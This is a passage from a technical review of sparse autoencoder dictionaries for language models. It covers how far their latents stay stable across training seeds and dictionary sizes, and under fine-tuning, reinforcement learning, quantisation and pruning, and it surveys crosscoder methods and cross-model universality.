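The classifier can be used on models other than the one it was trained on. On Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, it did almost as well as classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the six measurements to GPT-2's typical values. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. Anyone applying the classifier to a new model family would therefore have to rescale the measurements first, but they wouldn't need stability labels for that.

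"Stable" is a weaker label here than in the study with 96 SAEs. A latent that reappears 80% of the time would have a match in both of two other runs 64% of the time, so it would often count as stable. Lim and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with five seeds, and the AUROC for neighbour crowding rose from 0.812 to 0.857.

In the same study, stability collapsed when the number of active latents rose to 256. The stable share of the dictionary was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. Most latents in that last dictionary never fired, but this explains only part of the drop, since only about 16% of those that fired regularly were stable. A looser cutoff did not close the gap either. Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions, so a description with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and many different dictionaries may fit equally well.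 This is a guess at the cause, because the study rules out some explanations without establishing one.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

A new version of a dictionary may well have more latents than the old one. This can change what the latents represent, through a process called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64 text, which encodes data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger dictionary. One fired on the letters, one on the digits and one on encoded plain text.

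Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight GPT-2 SAEs ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They used a method called stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already had a version of the latent and now counts it twice. In GPT-2, a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7 with the nearest latent in the smaller SAE separated these cases reasonably well. They used 0.4 for two Gemma-2 dictionaries, so the usual cutoff does not apply to every dictionary.

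Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The other 879 did have a match, and since the smaller SAE has only 768 latents, some of those must match several latents in the larger one. If the larger SAE replaced the smaller one, the maintainers of a program that relied on such a latent would have to decide whether to switch to one of its matches or to all of them.

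Latents can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have a latent for each of the nine combinations and needs only one. Training rewards sparse descriptions, so it encourages the larger SAE to learn "blue square" even though "blue" and "square" are the simpler parts.

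To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of a latent's parts to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts captured only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task.

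Developers could avoid some of the trouble by keeping a dictionary's size and number of active latents the same across versions. But they usually make a dictionary larger to get finer distinctions, many of which arise when features split.

### Training for consistency

Some researchers think that SAE developers should treat instability as a fault to fix. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask the field to make consistency between runs a standard test of an SAE, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They argue that researchers otherwise have to interpret every new dictionary from the beginning, and that steering or unlearning based on a particular latent already assumes that the latent is a well-defined thing. They propose a score that takes the best one-to-one matching between two dictionaries and averages the absolute cosines of the pairs:

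score(A, A′) = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|

Here n is the number of latents, and a′ᵢ is the partner of aᵢ. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80.

This does not contradict the 30% and 42% reported by Paulo and Belrose, because an average cosine similarity is not a share of latents. If 60% of latents returned exactly and the other 40% had partners at a cosine of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the cutoff. Similarity also varied widely with how often latents fired. Those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51, while the most frequent ones averaged 0.96. A monitor for rare events would depend on rarely firing latents, which return least reliably.

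Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect consistency. Suppose that no two different combinations of k latents can produce the same activation. If an SAE then reconstructs every activation perfectly with k latents, and the data are rich enough, only one dictionary is possible apart from the order and scale of its entries. The theorem needs k × C(m, k)² suitable examples to guarantee this, where m is the number of latents and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For m = 16 and k = 3, that is 940,800. Their test at this size used only 50,000 examples, and TopK SAEs still recovered the true features with a score of 0.97. Training can evidently succeed with far fewer examples than the theorem requires, but for a dictionary with thousands of latents, no dataset could come near the required number.

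Studies differ on which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and its variant BatchTopK most consistent when each type used the settings that maximized its consistency score. Gerasimov and colleagues found TopK less stable than the alternatives. The table gives some of their results for GPT-2, with the share of the variation in activations that each SAE reconstructs. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents.

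| SAE type | Active latents | Variation reconstructed | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The most stable SAEs tend to reconstruct less well, but the trade-off isn't strict. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents reconstructs as well as a TopK SAE with 80 and has a third as many unstable latents.

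Several newer designs aim directly for consistency. An ordinary encoder estimates all the feature strengths in a single step, and these estimates can be poor even when the dictionary is nearly correct. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) introduce ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a small optimisation that searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation. They tested it on two language models and two vision models. Matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six other designs but only 1.9% above the best of them. ConSDL takes more compute to train, and the models tested were small.

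A consistency score can also rise because the dictionary contains near-duplicate latents. ConSDL penalizes latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. Without this penalty, the score on Pythia-160M was slightly higher (0.84 instead of 0.81), but 3,191 of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. A method that gives consistent features across seeds also may not do so across dictionary sizes. When Choi and colleagues made the dictionary for a vision model four times larger, a ConSDL latent for golden retrievers was replaced by six latents for details such as fur, tails and puppies, whereas ReLU and TopK SAEs kept an almost identical retriever latent.

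Other proposals change different parts of training. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, show theoretically why standard SAEs are unstable and modify TopK to make the solution nearly unique. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train latents in a strict order, which in principle would also make their index numbers meaningful. *Aligned Training* (2026) adds a constraint on the grounds that ordinary SAE training leaves too much undetermined. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains on text the model generated instead of an outside dataset.

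Combining several runs can also improve stability without a new training method. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Its automatic explanations scored somewhat higher (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of isolating concepts. The further training also made some latents less stable again. Even so, a provider able to train several SAEs could publish the pooled dictionary with a reappearance estimate for each latent.

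### Whether graphs of interactions carry over

Researchers also use dictionaries to describe how one latent influences another. Each link in an attribution graph records how much a latent's score would change if a latent in an earlier layer became slightly stronger. Researchers can use such a graph to explain how a model arrives at an answer, and the explanation would be more convincing if a second pair of dictionaries produced the same graph.

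Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this with TopK SAEs trained from six seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Li tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than an empty graph, one-to-one matching of latents scored 0.22. The score rose to 0.57 when each vector in one dictionary could be matched to a combination of vectors in the other. Only 20% of decoder vectors had a single good counterpart. Much of the structure therefore survives retraining, but not as links between the same individual latents.

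A graph usually includes only the latents that are active on a given input, which lowers the score. For the part of the graph that involves one seed's active latents, Li's score was 0.85 using all of the other seed's latents and 0.47 using only its active ones. Most of the loss comes from latents that narrowly missed being active. These SAEs keep only the 32 highest-scoring latents, so a concept that ranks 32nd in one dictionary is in the graph, while the same concept ranked 33rd in another is not. Restoring the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss.

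Reusing the same seed may not solve this problem for a provider. Li also trained two pairs of SAEs from identical starting weights, but gave the two SAEs in each pair the training data in different orders. Leaving out inactive latents lowered the score by 0.34, almost as much as the 0.38 between different seeds. The studies by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the data fixed, which probably makes latents easier to match. Their figures may overstate how well latents would match after a retraining that also uses new or reshuffled data.

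### A useful description or a discovery

Paulo and Belrose conclude from the disagreement between runs that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a list of the model's true features, since independent runs would be expected to agree on such a list. They note that latents without a counterpart in the other SAE can still be easy to interpret, so a single run evidently misses some meaningful patterns. For example, one such latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicts well when it will fire.

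Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is achievable, and that even a merely practical description is more useful if its parts are stable. The strongest evidence for their view is the latents that reappear almost every time the SAE is retrained. Few latents reappeared when GPT-2 had random weights, so the stable ones must reflect something GPT-2 learned in training rather than just the SAE method.

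Agreement between runs is good evidence that a feature is real. Across 16 artificial datasets, Choi and colleagues found that SAEs with more consistent directions usually came closer to the true features (a correlation of 0.90). But agreement isn't proof, because all the runs share the same objective. If a latent for "blue square" makes the code sparser, every seed may learn it, even if the model doesn't treat that combination as a unit. Runs can also disagree without being wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial datasets, the SAEs had twice as many latents as there were true features. They matched the true features with a score of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77, because an SAE could represent the same feature in several good ways.

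Judging individual latents seems more sensible than judging whole dictionaries. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 experiments behave like features that training discovered, at least for a given dictionary size and number of active latents. Many of the others look more like one of several possible choices of axes. Someone who builds on a latent needs to know which kind it is, and can get a reasonable estimate from a few extra runs or from its neighbour crowding.

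A provider can protect existing users without resolving the debate. It can publish the new dictionary under a new name and keep the old one available, since the old one works exactly as well as before as long as the model stays the same.

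## What compression and fine-tuning do to a fixed dictionary

Few people have the resources to train and interpret new SAEs for every fine-tuned or compressed copy of a model. They wouldn't need to if the original model's dictionary still described the changed copy.

### From a base model to its chat version

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model partly through supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of good answers. Two recent papers cite a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, for nearly opposite points. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that base SAEs can work on chat models, while *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) cites it for how fragile an SAE's reconstructions are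 after fine-tuning. The result depends largely on whether one tests the dictionary as a whole or its individual latents.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, tested whole dictionaries on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in a masked sequence over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on the base and instruction-tuned versions. They then replaced the instruction-tuned model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how much its predictions got worse. At five layers between 1 and 23, the base-trained SAEs did almost as well as the instruction-trained ones. At layer 27, the deepest, the base-trained SAE did much more harm than the instruction-trained one when the model was answering instructions.

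This suggests that a base dictionary can still reconstruct most of a chat model's activations. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a particular latent still fires on the same text, because different combinations of latents can give nearly the same reconstruction.

Chopra compared the latents themselves, using Gemma 3 1B and Google's published SAEs for it. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of the model separately on four tasks, three with 2,000 training examples and the fourth with 50. Chopra then ran the same test texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and encoded both sets of activations with the same frozen dictionary of about 262,000 latents. The table gives the before-and-after cosine similarity, where 1 means that the direction didn't change.

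| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools, 50 examples | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

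The latents changed far more than the activations on every task, and more at layer 22 than at layer 7. They also changed quickly. With MultiNLI, the latents at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples, more than half of the total drop.

### How small movements switch latents on and off

The SAEs in this experiment use JumpReLU thresholds. Suppose four latents have thresholds of 1 and score 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 on some token. After fine-tuning, they score 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is 0.99. But the SAE sets every score below 1 to zero, so its output changes from (1.1, 1.1, 0, 0) to (0, 1.1, 1.1, 0), and the similarity falls to 0.5. The same 0.2 drop would barely affect a latent that scored 5, because its score would stay well above the threshold.

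The activations may also be less stable than their similarity suggests. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, at which two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of that length. Activations from one layer also tend to share a large component whatever the text. If that component has length 5 and the part that depends on the text has length 1, then (5, 1, 0) might become (5, 0, 1). The similarity would still be 0.96, although the part that depends on the text has turned by 90 degrees. Chopra's figures don't separate this effect from the effect of thresholds, so we can't use them to estimate how many latents would be safe simply because they fire strongly.

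To find out which latents fine-tuning disturbs, Chopra calculated the main directions in which activations had moved, shifted the original activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. Many had no obvious connection to the task. For the model fine-tuned on MultiNLI, which involves no programming, four of the ten latents examined at layer 22 were about code. Ten is a small sample, but the result suggests it is risky to assume that fine-tuning leaves a latent unchanged because the data was about something else.

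Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly disturbs early layers, because 30 latents flipped at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. This evidence looks weak because the method keeps the ten most affected latents for each direction it flags as unusual. The totals therefore mostly reflect the number of directions flagged, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### Quantisation and pruning

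Compression has no training task, so it might alter a model's features less than fine-tuning does. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested this with round-to-nearest, the simplest way to quantise a model. This method divides the range of each group of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest step. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the steps at 4 bits are 0.1 wide, and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. At 8 bits the steps are about 0.0055 wide, and the same weight becomes 0.259.

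Duan used the same SAE to encode the activations of the original and quantised models on the same tokens. Duan counted a latent as surviving if its strengths in the two models had a correlation above 0.9. The table compares survival with the change in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower is better, and developers often use perplexity to decide whether a compressed model is good enough.

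| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: perplexity | Pythia-70M: latents surviving | Gemma-2 2B: perplexity | Gemma-2 2B: latents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 8 bits, nearly all latents survived. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of its latents fell below the cutoff, so a developer who looked only at perplexity would have missed the change. The improvement is somewhat suspect because Gemma's perplexity before quantisation was far higher than expected for this model, at 459 in this test and 46 in a second test that gave it more context. This problem doesn't affect the survival figures, which come from comparing latents directly.

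The share of latents that survive also depends on the correlation cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. Most of the latents that failed at 6 bits were degraded but still recognisable. At that precision, 48.7% of Gemma's latents had correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, and none were lower. At 4 bits, more than half were below 0.5.

A latent can also survive by this measure and still fail a monitor with a fixed threshold, because correlation ignores changes in overall strength.

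The best single predictor of survival was the latent's peak strength in the original model. At 6 bits, only 5% of the Gemma latents in the lowest quarter for peak strength survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. For Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%. This fits the threshold example, in which a strong latent can stay active after a shift that switches a weak one off. Peak strength is also useful in practice because the owner of a handle can measure it before anyone compresses the model. A simple classifier using four such measurements from the original model predicted survival with an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma.

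The experiment included only latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, which could leave out a latent for a rare kind of dangerous request. Among the latents tested, those that fired more often were more vulnerable, but nobody knows whether that pattern continues below the cutoff. Developers who compress a model to 4 bits tend to use methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which reduce the rounding error, so the bottom row of the table is probably too pessimistic for their models.

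Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Duan removed the smallest 16% to 18% of weights, enough to raise perplexity about as much as 6-bit quantisation did. The two methods damaged largely the same latents, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between their damage scores in both models. Testing a handle against one kind of compression therefore gives a fair idea of how it would do under the other.

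Reconstruction error can again understate how much the latents change. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied Google's published SAE to a copy of Gemma 3 1B with the smallest half of its weights removed. The SAE failed to reconstruct 7.7% of the variation in activations, up from 1.1% for the intact model, while the average number of active latents per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. They also removed the same share of weights with Wanda, a pruning method that also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are. This left only 2.4% of the variation unreconstructed and 11.0 latents active, so the pruning method can matter as much as the number of weights removed.

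### Looking for features the old dictionary lacks

A frozen dictionary can describe a new model only in terms of the old model's features. If fine-tuning has added a feature, the old dictionary has no latent for it. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns one shared dictionary for two models. It reads the activations of both models on the same text and calculates one strength fⱼ for each latent j, but each latent has a separate direction for each model:

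ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat

Training minimises the reconstruction errors for both models plus a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps the strengths sparse:

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the length of the direction d. If only the chat model has a feature, the base direction has nothing to reconstruct and should shrink to zero. To find such latents, researchers calculate the relative decoder norm:

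Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖dⱼ_chat‖ − ‖dⱼ_base‖) / max(‖dⱼ_chat‖, ‖dⱼ_base‖))

A value of 1 means only the chat model uses the latent, 0 means only the base model does, and 0.5 means the latent's directions in the two models are equally long. A latent usually counts as chat-only above 0.9 and as shared between 0.4 and 0.6. The formula ignores angles, so the two directions of a "shared" latent could point quite different ways. Anyone reusing an old direction would have to check the angle separately.

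Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the penalty can make old features look new in two ways. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1, λ is 0.4, and the concept has length 1 in the chat model but only 0.15 in the base model. Training then sets each decoder length d to minimise (true length − d)² + 0.4d, which makes d 0.2 less than the true length, or zero if that would be negative. The chat direction ends up with length 0.8 and the base direction with length 0, so Δ is 1. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has a weak version of the concept.

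Minder and colleagues call the second problem latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept, the crosscoder can capture it with one shared latent or with a chat-only and a base-only latent that fire together. The penalty adds up the lengths, so it is the same either way, and training doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

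To detect these false positives, they measured how well a supposedly chat-only latent explained the base model's activations. They multiplied the latent's contribution by a factor β, chose the β that best fit the base activations, and divided it by the β that best fit the chat activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They repeated the calculation on what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct to detect shrinkage, and on the reconstruction to detect decoupling.

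The test was applied to crosscoders trained on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B. A crosscoder with the original penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch. BatchTopK has no penalty on length, and splitting a concept takes up two of the limited places instead of one. This crosscoder labelled fewer latents as chat-only, but most of them passed. Its 3,176 latents with the highest Δ included more that were genuinely specific to the chat model than the original crosscoder's 3,176 did, however strict the cutoff.

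The corrected latents also mattered more for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. At the start of each answer, where the two models differ most, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the rest.

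Some of the genuine latents fire when a user states something false or asks about the model's feelings. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn. A base model makes little use of these tokens, so a dictionary trained on a base model probably describes them badly.

Even a corrected crosscoder gives an incomplete list of what has changed. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire on different text, a distinction the owner of an existing latent needs. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct also accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part they reconstructed.

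Crosscoders are weakest when fine-tuning is narrow. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a small, rare change contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so the few latents that can be active at once go to common features that both models share. Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and adds a loss term that trains these latents to predict how the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the base model's. They tested it on ten models that had been deliberately trained to have a narrow habit, such as believing a false fact or hiding a particular word. The method found latents that changed the habit when used for steering, while earlier crosscoders found none with a comparable effect. If an ordinary crosscoder finds nothing new after a small fine-tune, a monitor's owner therefore has only weak evidence that nothing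 important changed.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without showing the model how to reach them. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared its effect on features with that of supervised fine-tuning. For both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, they trained one version with each method on the same maths data. The supervised versions learned from a teacher model's complete reasoning, while the reinforcement learning versions got feedback only on whether their final answers were correct.

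Shi and colleagues then trained a crosscoder on all three models at once and measured each model's share of each latent's total decoder length. Each model has a one-third share of a fully shared latent, and a share near 1 means the latent belongs almost entirely to one model. In pairwise comparisons with the base model, most latents were shared. In the joint comparison, supervised fine-tuning produced a substantial number of latents that were strongly specific to the supervised model, and reinforcement learning produced far fewer. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has. As support, they report that amplifying a small group of latents in the base model let it solve some problems that only the reinforcement-learning model had solved before.

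The size of this contrast is uncertain. The study used the same kind of length penalty and decoder-length score that Minder and colleagues found misleading, and it reports distributions but does not count the latents that pass a stricter test. Some of the features that supervised fine-tuning seems to add may be weak existing features that it greatly strengthened. However, the error affects both kinds of training, so it would have to affect one much more than the other to produce the whole difference.

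Tsatsos found the same contrast in how far activations moved, and behaviour also changed in line with the features. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning. It seems reasonable to expect an old dictionary to last longer under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, at least for training runs like these.

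Shi and colleagues also tracked the 50 most model-specific latents over the course of training. The list stayed fairly stable under supervised fine-tuning but changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next under reinforcement learning. They interpret this turnover as continuing reorganisation, but it could have more mundane causes. When few latents are strongly specific, small differences separate the top 50, so chance can change which ones make the list. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, so latents with the same number need not correspond across checkpoints.

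### Refitting an old dictionary

When a model has changed too much for a frozen SAE to work well, the repair that takes the least compute is to continue training the SAE on the new model's activations. Gupte and colleagues tested this in a deliberately harsh setting, training Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B for five generations, each time only on text that the previous generation had written. They trained a control copy of each model on the same amount of real text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

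The original SAEs got steadily worse over the generations. In Gemma the damage was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19, which is another case of late layers changing most. These results are all differences from the control, so zero damage means only that the SAE did no worse than it would have after the same amount of training on real text.

Refitting the SAE to each generation removed most of the extra reconstruction error, even at layer 19. Gupte and colleagues explain the repair with a simplified linear autoencoder that keeps only the k most important dimensions of an activation. The extra cost of using the old version is

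S = tr[(P_new − P_old) Σ]

where P_old and P_new are the projections onto the old and new sets of dimensions, and Σ describes how the new activations vary. For example, take activations with two dimensions, of which the autoencoder keeps the first because it used to vary most. If the variances become 4 and 6, the old autoencoder loses 6 and a refitted one, which would keep the second dimension, loses 4. The difference of 2 is the cost of the old dictionary, and refitting removes it.

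A good reconstruction does not determine the individual latents. Suppose two latents have strengths z₁ and z₂, and z₁ alone indicates whether a text is about sport. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees within their plane gives new strengths (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The reconstruction is identical, and a probe that reads both strengths can still recover z₁, but neither new latent is a clean detector for sport.

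Something like this seems to have happened in Pythia. Gupte and colleagues trained probes for 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession. Probes given every latent did about as well as in the control. Probes limited to the best one, two or five latents did worse with each generation, and refitting the SAE didn't fix this. The information was still there but had spread over more latents. In Gemma, refitting repaired most of the damage on the same test, while two tests that removed selected latents gave mixed results. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the difference between Pythia and Gemma could be chance.

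These tests choose the best latents afresh for each SAE, so they measure only whether some latent is useful for a task. They would give a perfect score even if latent 900 now did what latent 12 used to do. Refitting starts from the old dictionary and so keeps its numbering, which makes it easy to assume that the old labels still apply. Anyone who puts a refitted SAE behind an existing handle would have to run the old and new versions of the latent it refers to on the same text to check whether its label still applies.

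## Whether new and larger models learn the same features

Fine-tuning and compression start from an existing model, so the resulting model inherits most of the old arrangement of activations. A model trained from new random weights inherits none of it, so a feature identified in an older model could work on the new one only if both models had independently learned the same arrangement.

"Universality" can mean three things. Two models may encode the same concepts, so that each has some feature that responds to dogs. They may also arrange those concepts with the same geometry, so that "dog" is as close to "cat" and as far from "tax" in one model as in the other. Or they may represent each concept in the same layer and along the same direction in the same coordinates. Only in this third case would a feature taken from one model work unchanged in the other.

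In a toy case, an old model represents "cat" as (1, 0), "dog" as (0.8, 0.6) and "tax" as (0, 1). A new model represents them as (0, −1), (0.6, −0.8) and (1, 0). This is the old arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances and angles between the concepts are the same. A cat probe with weights (1, 0) gives "cat" a score of 1, "dog" 0.8 and "tax" 0 in the old model. In the new model, it gives "cat" 0, "dog" 0.6 and "tax" 1, so it now detects "tax" instead of "cat".

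Nothing in ordinary training makes two models represent a concept in the same direction, because a model with rotated axes can make the same predictions. The arrangement a model ends up with depends on chance, such as its starting weights. If a concept's old and new directions are unrelated, the cosine between them is typically around 1/√d, where d is the model's width. For a width of 4,096 that is about 0.016, so a frozen probe's score would barely depend on the concept.

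### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality" as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The researchers gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured whether both kinds of model represented the same items as similar. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely.

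One of their measures, mutual k-nearest neighbours, finds the k items closest to each item in each model and calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. If k is 10 and a picture and its caption share four neighbours, the score for that item is 0.4. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform". So even if the hypothesis is entirely true, it implies at most that models share geometry. It does not imply that a feature has the same address in each model.

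Researchers have looked for the same kind of agreement between SAE dictionaries. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two models with the same tokeniser and paired each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activity was most correlated with it. They then compared how the paired latents' decoder directions were arranged, using two measures that ignore rotation:

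- SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis) drops the minor dimensions of each space, looks for linear combinations of the remaining ones that correlate most strongly between the models, and averages those correlations.
- RSA (representational similarity analysis) lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists.

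For layer 11 of Gemma-2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Random pairings scored 0.009 and 0.0004. The agreement is clearly not chance, but it is much weaker under RSA, which requires distances to match, than under SVCCA, which allows one space to be stretched or sheared to fit the other.

These scores also describe only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed latents that fire mainly on tokens such as spaces and punctuation, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. This filtering is reasonable for testing whether some features are universal, but someone who relies on an arbitrary latent also needs to know about the other 80%.

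The study compared only one pair of releases with the same shape, the chat version of Llama 3 8B and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 25, SVCCA was only 0.3, with 7% of the pairs kept. These figures don't measure how much Llama changed between releases, because the two dictionaries also had different sizes and sparsity rules, and only one of the models was a chat model.

In some layer pairs, the paired latents had an average activity correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score of about 0.03. They fired on much the same text, but their directions were arranged quite differently, so shared concepts have to be distinguished from shared geometry.

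### How much of the mismatch comes from the model

Independently trained SAEs differ even on a single model, so a comparison between models needs a baseline. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a similarly sized Mamba model trained on the same dataset. Mamba carries information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent with the most similar activity over a million tokens. As baselines, they repeated the search with a second Pythia model and with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia.

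| What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed only | 0.81 |
| Model seed, and therefore the SAEs | 0.76 |
| Model design, and therefore the SAEs | 0.74 |

Changing only the SAE seed accounts for most of the drop from a perfect score of 1. Changing the model seed as well lowers the score by another 0.05, and switching from a transformer to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. That last figure may slightly understate the difference, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many latents to choose from. Still, this is strong evidence that the two architectures learn many of the same concepts, at least when trained on the same data.

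Wang and colleagues found that pairs of latents with correlations near 1 mostly fire on single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Latents for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and some of those pairs respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. A safety monitor is more likely to depend on a complex pattern than on a single token, so the average correlation of 0.74 may overstate how closely the latents it uses would match.

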